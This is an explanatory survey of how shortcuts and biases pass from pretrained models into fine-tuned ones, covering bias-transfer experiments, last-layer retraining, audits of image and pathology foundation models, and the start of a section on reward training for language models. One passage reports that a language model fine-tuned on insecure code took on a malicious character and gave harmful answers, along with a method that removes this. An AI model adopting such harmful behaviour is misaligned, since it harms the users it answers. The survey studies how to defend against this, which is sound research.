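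The amount of target data also mattered. The choice of source network stopped affecting bias at about 512 fine-tuning pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky next tried to reduce bias by changing the share of women among the fine-tuning faces with a given attribute. Their data had equal numbers of men and women, so a share of 50% would mean no correlation between gender and the attribute. At 20%, four out of five faces with bags under the eyes are men, and raising the share to 30% weakens the correlation. The table shows the results for MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. The test set stayed at 20% throughout.

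| Share of women | AUC, new pictures | Bias, new pictures | AUC, reweighted | Bias, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Collecting new pictures to reach 30% cut the bias by 41% without lowering the AUC. Giving more weight to some of the existing pictures had a smaller effect. With only 128 pictures, the mix had to change more to reduce bias. A similar test on photographs of chairs also worked, but results on everyday objects were less consistent.

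In this experiment, the fine-tuning data themselves contained the correlation, so weakening the correlation removed some bias that those data would have caused with any source network. The 41% therefore does not measure how much inherited bias fine-tuning can erase. Better evidence for that comes from the comparison in which differently pretrained networks became equally biased as the number of fine-tuning pictures grew.

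Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This fits the yellow square result, since fine-tuning all layers on balanced target data removed the bias. It does not explain why gender bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced pictures in the experiment on young and old faces. The source and target tasks there were the same, so the network may have started with few errors for fine-tuning to correct. Salman and colleagues also used the architecture most affected by the square and kept training settings fixed, while Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best settings.

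### The same question in language models

The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes a language model picks up in pretraining cause biased behaviour after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, using RoBERTa on two tasks. One was to identify a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography with the pronouns removed, and the other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they added noise to the pretrained model's word representations, subtracted directions associated with bias, or replaced all its weights with random ones.

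Steed and colleagues found that changing the pretrained model had little effect on bias after fine-tuning. Pretraining raised accuracy at identifying occupations from 80.4% to 86.3%, but the pattern of bias across occupations was nearly the same without it, with a correlation of 0.93. However much bias they subtracted before fine-tuning, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the biography had originally used "he". On the toxicity task, noise or random weights modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink.

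The fine-tuning data predicted the remaining bias better. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the model's accuracy on women relative to men. But including equal numbers of men and women in each occupation hardly changed the pretrained model's behaviour. Steed and colleagues reason that the counts are only a proxy for bias in the data, because rebalancing doesn't change the wording of the biographies. Their regression therefore doesn't show that the proportions themselves cause the bias.

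*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had more success with changes made in advance. It fine-tuned a language model on one task with a training objective that penalised bias, then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on another task without the penalty. The reduction in bias could carry over to the second task. The method trains the whole encoder on a related task, which may change more of what the later task uses than subtracting a few directions from word representations does.

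Across these experiments, the result depends largely on which errors fine-tuning can correct. If a cue never occurs in the target data, relying on it causes no errors there, and the source data determine how the network responds to it. If the cue occurs but doesn't predict the label, fine-tuning can override what the network learned from the source data, provided enough weights can change and there are enough examples. If the cue predicts the label in the target data as it did in the source data, relying on it causes few errors for fine-tuning to correct, and the shortcut can raise the benchmark score.

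### Core features that are present but unused

A network that follows a shortcut may lack the core feature, or it may compute the core feature but give it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished these cases using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds. In the standard version, only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land or a land bird on water.

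Experimenters usually measure performance on such data by worst-group accuracy. They group the test pictures by label and cue, such as water birds on land, and report the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group. A network that judges only by the background scores 95% on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data, but 0% on its worst group.

Kirichenko and colleagues also made a version in which the background always matched the bird. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on this version had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, it scored 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. So the first network could recognise the birds almost as well, but it often classified pictures by the background when there was one. ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so pretraining may have supplied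 much of this ability to recognise them.

They therefore corrected the model by discarding its last layer, freezing the rest of the network, and training a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. They tested this method on two image benchmarks with ResNet-50 and two text benchmarks with BERT. The text benchmarks were MultiNLI, which involves classifying how one sentence relates to another, and CivilComments, which involves classifying whether a comment is toxic.

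| Benchmark | Spurious cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

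Worst-group accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, while average accuracy fell. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. Anyone choosing between the two networks by average accuracy would pick the one that relies more on the shortcut.

Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the group it does worst on, reached worst-group scores of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. It needs group labels for all the training data, yet it was clearly better only on MultiNLI. This supports the view that the ordinary networks had already learned most of the features they needed.

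The core feature can also be missing. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Shah and colleagues' joined pictures of digits and vehicles. When the digit always predicted the label, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle well. When the digit was right in 99% of training pictures, the new layer identified the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone. When items of clothing replaced the vehicles, the new layer identified the clothing accurately even if the digit was always right. In these experiments, the core feature was hard to recover only when the digit was both perfectly reliable and much simpler than the core feature. Since a new layer can sometimes read a feature that the network hasn't learned, as with Bob's digits, Kirichenko and colleagues also checked their results against an additional baseline.

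Retraining only the last layer has less effect when the preference for a cue also lies in earlier layers. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, ResNet-50 classified by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

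Depth may also explain why balanced target data did not fully remove the yellow square's effect on the frozen networks of Salman and colleagues. A new last layer can ignore a cue only if the frozen layers represent it separately from the features the target task needs. Backgrounds may be easier to separate from birds than the square was from the target objects.

### Where in the network the shortcut forms

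Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained different parts of one network on different data. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the output layer. For each split, some blocks learned from data with a spurious cue while the others learned from the same data without it. All blocks trained at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours. Tsoy and Konstantinov then measured errors on test data in which the cue predicted nothing, and defined two quantities for the early blocks:

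encoding = error with the cue in all training − error when the early blocks train without it

forgetting = error when only the early blocks train with the cue − error with no cue in any training

Encoding measures how far the early blocks lead the later ones to use the cue. Forgetting measures how much damage remains when the later blocks learn from clean data. Tsoy and Konstantinov moved the split one block at a time to calculate what each block added. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet, as percentages of the extra error that the cue caused. The cue was a digit watermark in the CIFAR-10 pictures and gender in the CelebA task, which was to predict hair colour.

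| Measure and dataset | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
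| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

In all four architectures tested, encoding came earlier in the network than forgetting, but how early it came depended on the cue. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of watermarks. In every architecture, the fifth block accounted for about 60% of the encoding of gender in CelebA.

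The output layer accounted for 67% to 88% of forgetting. The term "forgetting" is misleading here because most of the core feature survived in the layers below, in agreement with Kirichenko and colleagues. On Waterbirds, the cue raised ResNet-18's error from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training only the output layer on clean data would remove 67% of that increase, leaving an error of about 7.4%.

The output layer contributed little to encoding the cue. When the lower layers had trained without the cue, training the output layer on data containing it caused almost no extra error on watermarks and backgrounds, and somewhat more on gender. In transfer learning, frozen source features that do not favour a cue may therefore protect against it even when the target data contain it. However, the lower layers in these experiments had learned the target task itself from clean data, which developers often don't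 have.

No single block fully explained either process. The dataset and architecture accounted for more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happened, and Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods for correcting shortcuts layer by layer need to suit the particular dataset and architecture.

### Removing a shortcut from the fine-tuning update

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model may be able to remove a shortcut without any more training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract each weight matrix of the original model from the same matrix after fine-tuning. The difference is the update, and a singular value decomposition splits it into simple components:

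update = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input, *v*, and adds to one direction in the layer's output, *u*. The numbers σ are the components' sizes, in decreasing order. Sun and Troitskii keep only the largest components and add them back to the original weights.

Sun and Troitskii tried this on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, each fine-tuned on CivilComments, MultiNLI and two other text benchmarks. They measured the gap in accuracy between groups for which the shortcut works and groups for which it fails. In each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they could shrink the gap by 23% to 68% while losing less than two points of accuracy. The best results came from keeping 5% to 20% of the components. In the abstract, they claim up to a fivefold reduction, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold. They also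 chose the number of components for each combination by looking at the gap, which requires group labels, although the removal method needs none.

Their controls show that it matters which components are kept. On CivilComments, keeping the smallest components made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. They also compared LoRA, which restricts the update to a few components from the start, and found that it left a larger gap at the same accuracy.

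As a boundary case, Sun and Troitskii put a marker at the start of every negative film review in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker so heavily that it scored 51% on a balanced test, compared with 88% for the original model. Removing components both raised accuracy and reduced the gap, because it moved the model back towards the original. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that, on the other benchmarks, they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from removing the shortcut selectively and how much from undoing part of the fine-tuning. They did not directly examine what the small components represent, and they tested only classification tasks with clearly defined cues.

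Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, found the unwanted feature in the largest component instead. They studied features that run through a whole dataset. For example, a model fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code can adopt a malicious character that affects its answers on unrelated topics. Their method fine-tunes once with LoRA, records the largest component in each layer, and discards the rest. It then fine-tunes again from the original model, subtracting the part of every gradient that lies along the recorded component. This prevents new reliance on the feature without deleting what the original model had already learned about it.

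They prove that the largest component matches the unwanted feature under three assumptions: the feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task is varied, and the feature's pull is much stronger than the task's average pull. If *S* is the strength of the feature's pull, *T* that of the task's, and *r* the number of directions over which the task spreads, then, apart from sampling noise,

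match ≥ 1 − 2*T* / (*S*√*r*)

where 1 is a perfect match. With *S* five times *T* and *r* equal to 16, the match is at least 0.9.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the method on a model with 32 billion weights fine-tuned on insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of the model's responses to general questions were harmful, or 4.0% after excluding incoherent ones. Their method reduced both figures to zero. The model still wrote insecure code, its training task, 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. As a control, they used labelled answers to find the direction to subtract. The 4.0% figure then fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but rose again to 3.3% after two.

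The correction helped less on real text. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mostly right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised its probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473 without the correction and to 0.397 with it. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality score for financial advice from 1.69 to 0.77 without the correction and to 0.99 with it.

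The two 2026 papers may be compatible, since Sun and Troitskii used full fine-tuning on cues that hold in only part of the data, while Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used LoRA on features present in most or all of it. But a developer who doesn't know which kind of cue the data contain can't tell from the order alone which components to remove. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the largest component first and judging whether it represents something worth removing.

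## Audits of foundation models on medical and natural images

Salman and colleagues tested for a cue they had planted, but nobody knows in advance which cues a released foundation model has learned, and developers may reuse the model for tasks its makers never considered. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) searched for such cues in four released image models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements.

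All four models learned without class labels. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learned to recognise two altered crops of a photograph as the same picture.

### Tracing similarity back to the image

Each of these models turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, Φ₁(*x*), Φ₂(*x*) and so on. The similarity of two images is the sum of the products:

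similarity = Φ₁(*x*)Φ₁(*x*′) + Φ₂(*x*)Φ₂(*x*′) + …

Kauffmann and colleagues traced this sum back to the pixels with a method called BiLRP. For each image, BiLRP starts from one of the numbers and works backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's value among the units that produced it in proportion to their contributions. It then multiplies the shares from one image by those from the other. For example, if one number is 2 for the first image and 3 for the second, their product adds 6 to the similarity. If printed text accounts for 80% of the 2 and 90% of the 3, the text in the two images accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 × 6, or about 4.3, of the 6.

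They first applied this to COVID-19. They had few X-rays of the disease, as in the early pandemic, so they combined 2,597 older images without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 images from a public GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID-19. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's frozen representation reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

The test set had 70 images with COVID-19, all from GitHub, and 70 without it, 45 from NIH and 25 from GitHub. The classifier got every NIH image right, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in ten (40%) of the 25 GitHub images without the disease. A program that only recognised the source, calling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative, would have scored 82.1%, so the classifier could have achieved most of its accuracy above chance without any medical knowledge. Because the 40% comes from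 only 25 images, the true rate could be quite different.

Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 images and found that much of it came from text printed on both. This makes text a likely cause of the false alarms, but tracing similarity doesn't show that removing the text would correct the classifier.

Kauffmann and colleagues had better evidence from ImageNet photographs, because they could change the cue in them. CLIP's similarity between two pictures of garbage trucks relied on a logo in the corner. On pictures of fish, all the models responded to the people in the photographs and hardly at all to the fish. The table shows how accurately classifiers built on each model named eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, before and after the cue stopped being informative. To make it uninformative, they added a logo to every truck picture, and for the fish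 they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. The supervised network was trained on class labels.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

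The logo had a large effect only on CLIP, which beat the supervised network by 1.2 points on the original truck images but trailed it by 2.7 points when every image had the logo. The fish results are less clear because images with people may be harder to classify. The supervised network also lost two points on those images, which leaves about 5.5 points of BarlowTwins' 7.5-point loss to explain.

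Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the models' reliance on these cues more to the training method than to the data. Text in a picture helps CLIP match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and BarlowTwins are trained to match two crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle of the photograph usually appears in both crops, so the models can match them without learning anything about the fish in the photograph.

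### One flaw, several target tasks

CLIP's reliance on text directly affected the truck classifier. The same reliance appeared in PubMedCLIP and probably affected the COVID-19 classifier. Developers could correct each classifier separately but would have to repeat the work for every new task.

Kauffmann and colleagues therefore repaired CLIP itself. They removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and a new truck classifier scored 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% with logos. This is good evidence that text had caused the drop, and that CLIP didn't need text to recognise trucks. They report the repair only for trucks, and it might well harm a task that requires reading, such as recognising road signs.

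Changes that seem to improve the data can also lower a model's performance. PatchCore finds manufacturing defects by using a pretrained network to compare features of a product photograph with those of flawless products. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into one number (1 is best), fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when Kauffmann and colleagues shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths jagged edges. PatchCore had partly relied on fine detail that the old method left in the pictures. Blurring the input raised the score to 0.97 with the old method and 0.96 with the new one.

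### Traces of the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 released image models, without any fine-tuning, for cues such as how strongly a file is compressed or which camera took the picture. People mostly can't see these cues, whereas they can see logos and faces once someone points them out.

The audit used two purpose-built datasets. FlickrExif contains 356,459 photographs from Flickr, each with the camera's record of its make and settings. PairCams contains 730 scenes, each photographed from the same angle with a modern smartphone and an older digital camera.

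Linear probes on CLIP and similar models identified which of six levels of JPEG compression an ImageNet image had more than 80% of the time. Probes might identify the make of camera from the subject of a photograph, since people may photograph birds with particular equipment. Ramos and colleagues therefore masked 95% of each picture, leaving only the edges, and used pictures by different photographers for training and testing. Probes on every CLIP-type model still identified the make more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

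They used PairCams to test whether the camera also affects performance on a task. Given a smartphone photograph, the model had to find the digital-camera photograph of the same scene in a collection. Every model did worse when the other photographs in the collection came from smartphones than when they came from digital cameras. One model's score fell from near-perfect to below 85%. The scenes were the same in both cases, so the type of camera must have caused the difference.

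The traces affected classification mainly when they lined up with the labels. Ramos and colleagues classified each ImageNet picture by its nearest neighbours in the representation. Accuracy changed considerably for some models when the compression level distinguished the correct class from all the others, but it was usually only slightly below normal when the researchers assigned compression levels at random.

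Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that camera properties are associated with image topics in common pretraining data. They sorted about 40 million captioned web images with camera records into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for example, tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated properties to 1 when one determines the other, and built three subsets of 6.4 million images with values of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. They then trained a CLIP-type network from scratch on each subset. The stronger the association, the more the camera interfered with finding the right scene in PairCams. The accuracy with which a probe could decode the camera showed no such clear pattern, so decoding accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the task.

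They also trained ResNet-50 on versions of ImageNet in which a chosen share of the images in each class had the same compression, so that compression was tied to class. As this share rose, accuracy fell on the original test images but increased on test images compressed in the same way as the training images. Probes of the network also became better at identifying the camera make and the amount of resizing, although neither had been tied to class. The network seems to have learned to pick up fine traces in images generally.

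This complicates Kauffmann and colleagues' view that the training method is mainly responsible, since only the data changed and the method stayed the same. But the method also matters, because when Stojnić and colleagues varied colours, blurred pictures and converted some to greyscale during training, sensitivity to both processing and cameras fell by a large factor. Accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%, though greyscale training would probably help with sketches whether or not it removed camera traces.

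### From COVID-19 X-rays to tissue slides

Medical researchers found this problem before foundation models were common. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Developers had taken the positive and negative images from different sources, so anything that identified the source predicted the disease. Using explanation methods, DeGrave and colleagues traced the predictions to confounding cues rather than signs of disease, and performance fell at new hospitals. They also warned that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut if the same cue works there.

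Kauffmann and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment had the same flaw in its data, but its classifier used the output of a pretrained model instead of the images themselves. Researchers have since studied this setup most closely in pathology, where specialists examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan the slices differently, so the images vary in colour and texture. Pathology foundation models learn from millions of such images, usually without labels.

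de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar representations, and calculated

original index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

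Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier identified the centre from Phikon-v2's representation 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

They then looked at the patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. This is direct evidence that the centre caused many of these errors, but only for this kind of classifier, which weights every feature equally. A trained output layer can learn to ignore features that don't help, as it did with the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

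### The robustness index

The original index has a weakness, which is that it counts neighbours with the same cancer type and the same centre on both sides of the fraction. Those neighbours can't show which property brought them close. Jonah Kömen and colleagues, including de Jong, corrected this in PathoROB, a public benchmark they published in 2026. Its index uses only the neighbours for which the two properties conflict:

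robustness index = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

*A* is the number of neighbours with the same biological class from a different hospital, and *B* is the number with a different class from the same hospital, both added up over all patches. Suppose that of 50 neighbours, 30 match on both, 15 match only on class and five match only on hospital. The original index divides all class matches by all hospital matches, which gives 45/35, or 1.29. The new one is *A*/(*A* + *B*), which gives 15/20, or 0.75. A new score of 1 means that all the neighbours matching on only one of the two match on class, and 0 means that they all match on hospital.

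The PathoROB benchmark covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, reports that probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy across 20 models. It also describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) quotes robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models, and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data.

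Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that the index leaves out most of the data in Camelyon, a PathoROB dataset of lymph node patches, with and without tumour, from five Dutch hospitals. On this dataset, the index uses only each patch's 11 nearest neighbours. Most of these match the patch on both class and hospital, so they don't count. For most of the models, fewer than a quarter of the patches had even one neighbour that counted.

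Grisi and colleagues therefore developed a measure that covers every patch. For each patch, they find the five nearest neighbours of type *A* and the five nearest of type *B*, however far away, and compare the average distances. The table gives their Camelyon results for eight of the 20 pathology models and for DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The last column is the share of patches whose *B* neighbours were on average at least as close as their *A* neighbours, meaning that the hospital mattered at least as much as the biology.

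| Model | Tumour decoded | Hospital decoded | Robustness index | Patches counted in index | Hospital outweighs biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 38.3% | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31.4% | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13.0% | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.375 | 14.4% | 47.0% |
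| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | 12.1% | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 68.0% | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L both scored 97.1% on the tumour test, but hospital information outweighed biological information for less than a quarter of CONCH's patches and nearly all of Hibou-L's. A developer who tested only for tumours would miss this difference. The two measures ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95, so the missing patches seem to affect individual scores more than the ranking. Grisi and colleagues also report that models with better margins lost less accuracy when probes were trained on data containing a shortcut.

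DINOv2-B had a higher robustness index than 12 of the 20 pathology models, and the hospital was harder to decode from its representation than from any of theirs, but it was the worst at finding tumours. Pretraining on tissue generally gave models more of the intended information, and in many cases even more information about where the slide came from.

*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that these models encode the hospital and scanner more prominently than biology. By Grisi and colleagues' measure, only seven of the 20 models encode the hospital more prominently than biology for the typical patch on Camelyon. One does on a dataset of several cancer types, and none do on a dataset of oesophageal tissue. But every model does so for some patches in each dataset.

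### Training against the hospital signature

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, tried to remove the signature from the models themselves by fine-tuning ten of them to be less sensitive to scanners and staining. They work at Waiv, a company that has released two of the resulting models. They tested the fine-tuned models on PathoROB and on three benchmarks of ordinary performance. The table gives the robustness index averaged over three datasets, the average score on 63 whole-slide tasks from Patho-Bench, and the accuracy of linear probes on small patches.

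| Model | Index, before | Index, after | Slides, before | Slides, after | Patches, before | Patches, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
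| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 84.8 | 85.1 |

The index rose for all ten models, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. On Camelyon, Phikon-v2 went from 0.019 to 0.702, although Filiot and colleagues had not used images from those hospitals in fine-tuning. In Phikon-v2's original representation, patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, while patches from the two hospitals with other scanners formed separate clusters. This suggests that much of the model's "hospital" signature probably came from the scanner.

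Filiot and colleagues report a 43% improvement in overall performance, measured as the average change in the models' summed ranks. The scores themselves changed much less, with the slide average rising from 54.9 to 56.6 and the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rising from 0.398 to 0.411. They also report no trade-off, which is true for most of the combined scores but not for every test. UNI2-h rose in rank on the patch benchmark because it became better calibrated and more resistant to deliberate attacks, but its scores for linear probing, learning from few examples and outlining tissue all fell slightly.

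Other methods do not change the pretrained weights. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues standardised the stain colours and corrected the representations afterwards, but accuracy still dropped across medical centres. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with strongly altered images. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information, and say only that the features may be more robust.

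### A ladder of evidence

These audits support claims of different strength, which form a ladder with four rungs:

1. The cue exists in the data and correlates with the label.
2. A probe can decode the cue from the representation.
3. The prediction depends on the cue, so changing the cue changes the answer.
4. Performance fails where the correlation is different.

Probes decoded the hospital almost perfectly from models with very different robustness scores, so being able to decode a cue is weak evidence that a model depends on it. A model can also depend on a cue without failing elsewhere, as DeGrave and colleagues warned. A failure at a new hospital may have another cause, such as sicker patients or blurred scans, so attributing the failure to a cue also requires evidence that the model depends on that cue.

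| Study | Highest rung with good support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Filiot and colleagues | 2 | How much less accuracy falls at a new hospital |
| Grisi and colleagues | 2, with a link to 3 | Whether losses in probes predict losses in clinics |
| de Jong and colleagues | 3, for nearest-neighbour classifiers | Whether trained classifiers make the same errors |
| Ramos and colleagues | 3 | Whether ordinary mixtures of cameras do much harm |
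| Stojnić and colleagues | 4, for strengthened correlations | How far the weaker natural ones raise benchmark scores |
| Kauffmann and colleagues, trucks | 4, with added logos | How often such logos occur in use |
| Kauffmann and colleagues, COVID-19 | 4, on ten errors | Whether text caused them |
| DeGrave and colleagues | 4 | Whether later pretrained models behave alike |

Validation on independent external data is the test that matters most to patients, but researchers often omit it. In the review by Phuntsho and colleagues, only 97 of 322 formally published comparisons of adapted medical models included a version validated this way.

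Models are sometimes robust when researchers do test them. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* examined seven AI models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models, including UNI-v2 and Virchow, were robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. In the experiments on planted cues, varied target data likewise helped fine-tuning to override a shortcut.

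### When the hospital carries clinical information

So far the hospital has counted as a nuisance, but it can say something true about the patient. Staff often use portable X-ray machines for people too ill to leave their beds, so traces of the machine are evidence of how ill someone is. Specialist hospitals also see more severe cases, and a doctor would take that into account. The proper calculation is

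odds of disease = odds at this hospital × strength of the evidence in the image

Suppose a visible sign is four times as common in patients with a disease as in those without it. At a hospital where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the sign has an 80% chance of having the disease. At a hospital where one patient in ten has the disease, the chance is 31%. A model with no information about the hospital, using the average rate of 30%, would give 63% at both, too low for the first hospital and far too high for the second.

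This is a good reason to use information about the hospital, but a weak reason to let a model infer that information from colours in the image. Staff know where they took the scan, so they can enter the local rate separately and update it when it changes. A model that infers the rate from the scanner's colours could make errors when the hospital buys a new scanner.

Removing the hospital signature is riskier when biology also differs between hospitals. If one hospital treats more advanced tumours, features that show how advanced a tumour is also help to identify the hospital. A method that penalises anything predictive of the hospital would weaken those features too. PathoROB partly reduces this problem by balancing its biological classes across hospitals, but patients within a class can still differ in age or severity. Such differences may also explain some of a probe's accuracy in predicting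 the hospital.

The published evidence of such harm is thin. In the pathology results above, the losses from fine-tuning were small, and Filiot and colleagues' benchmarks don't show whether any of them came from lost clinical information. On ordinary photographs, Stojnić and colleagues trained an extra layer to hide compression traces. It improved many models' performance on unfamiliar images but sometimes hurt that of DINOv2, which was already among the least sensitive to those traces. They also found that networks trained on data in which compression was strongly linked to class were better at telling AI-generated images from real photographs, a task for which the fine traces left by a camera are part of the intended information.

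## Language-model gains from training signals without correct content

Like image models, language models keep much of what they absorb in pretraining, and developers can mistake it for something the model learned later. When a pretrained model scores higher after further training on mathematics problems, developers usually conclude that it has learned some mathematics. Researchers have tested this conclusion much as they tested pretraining on nonsense, by removing the correct content from the later training and measuring how much of the gain remains.

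### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for that question.
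4. Training makes the wording of above-average responses more probable and that of below-average responses less probable.

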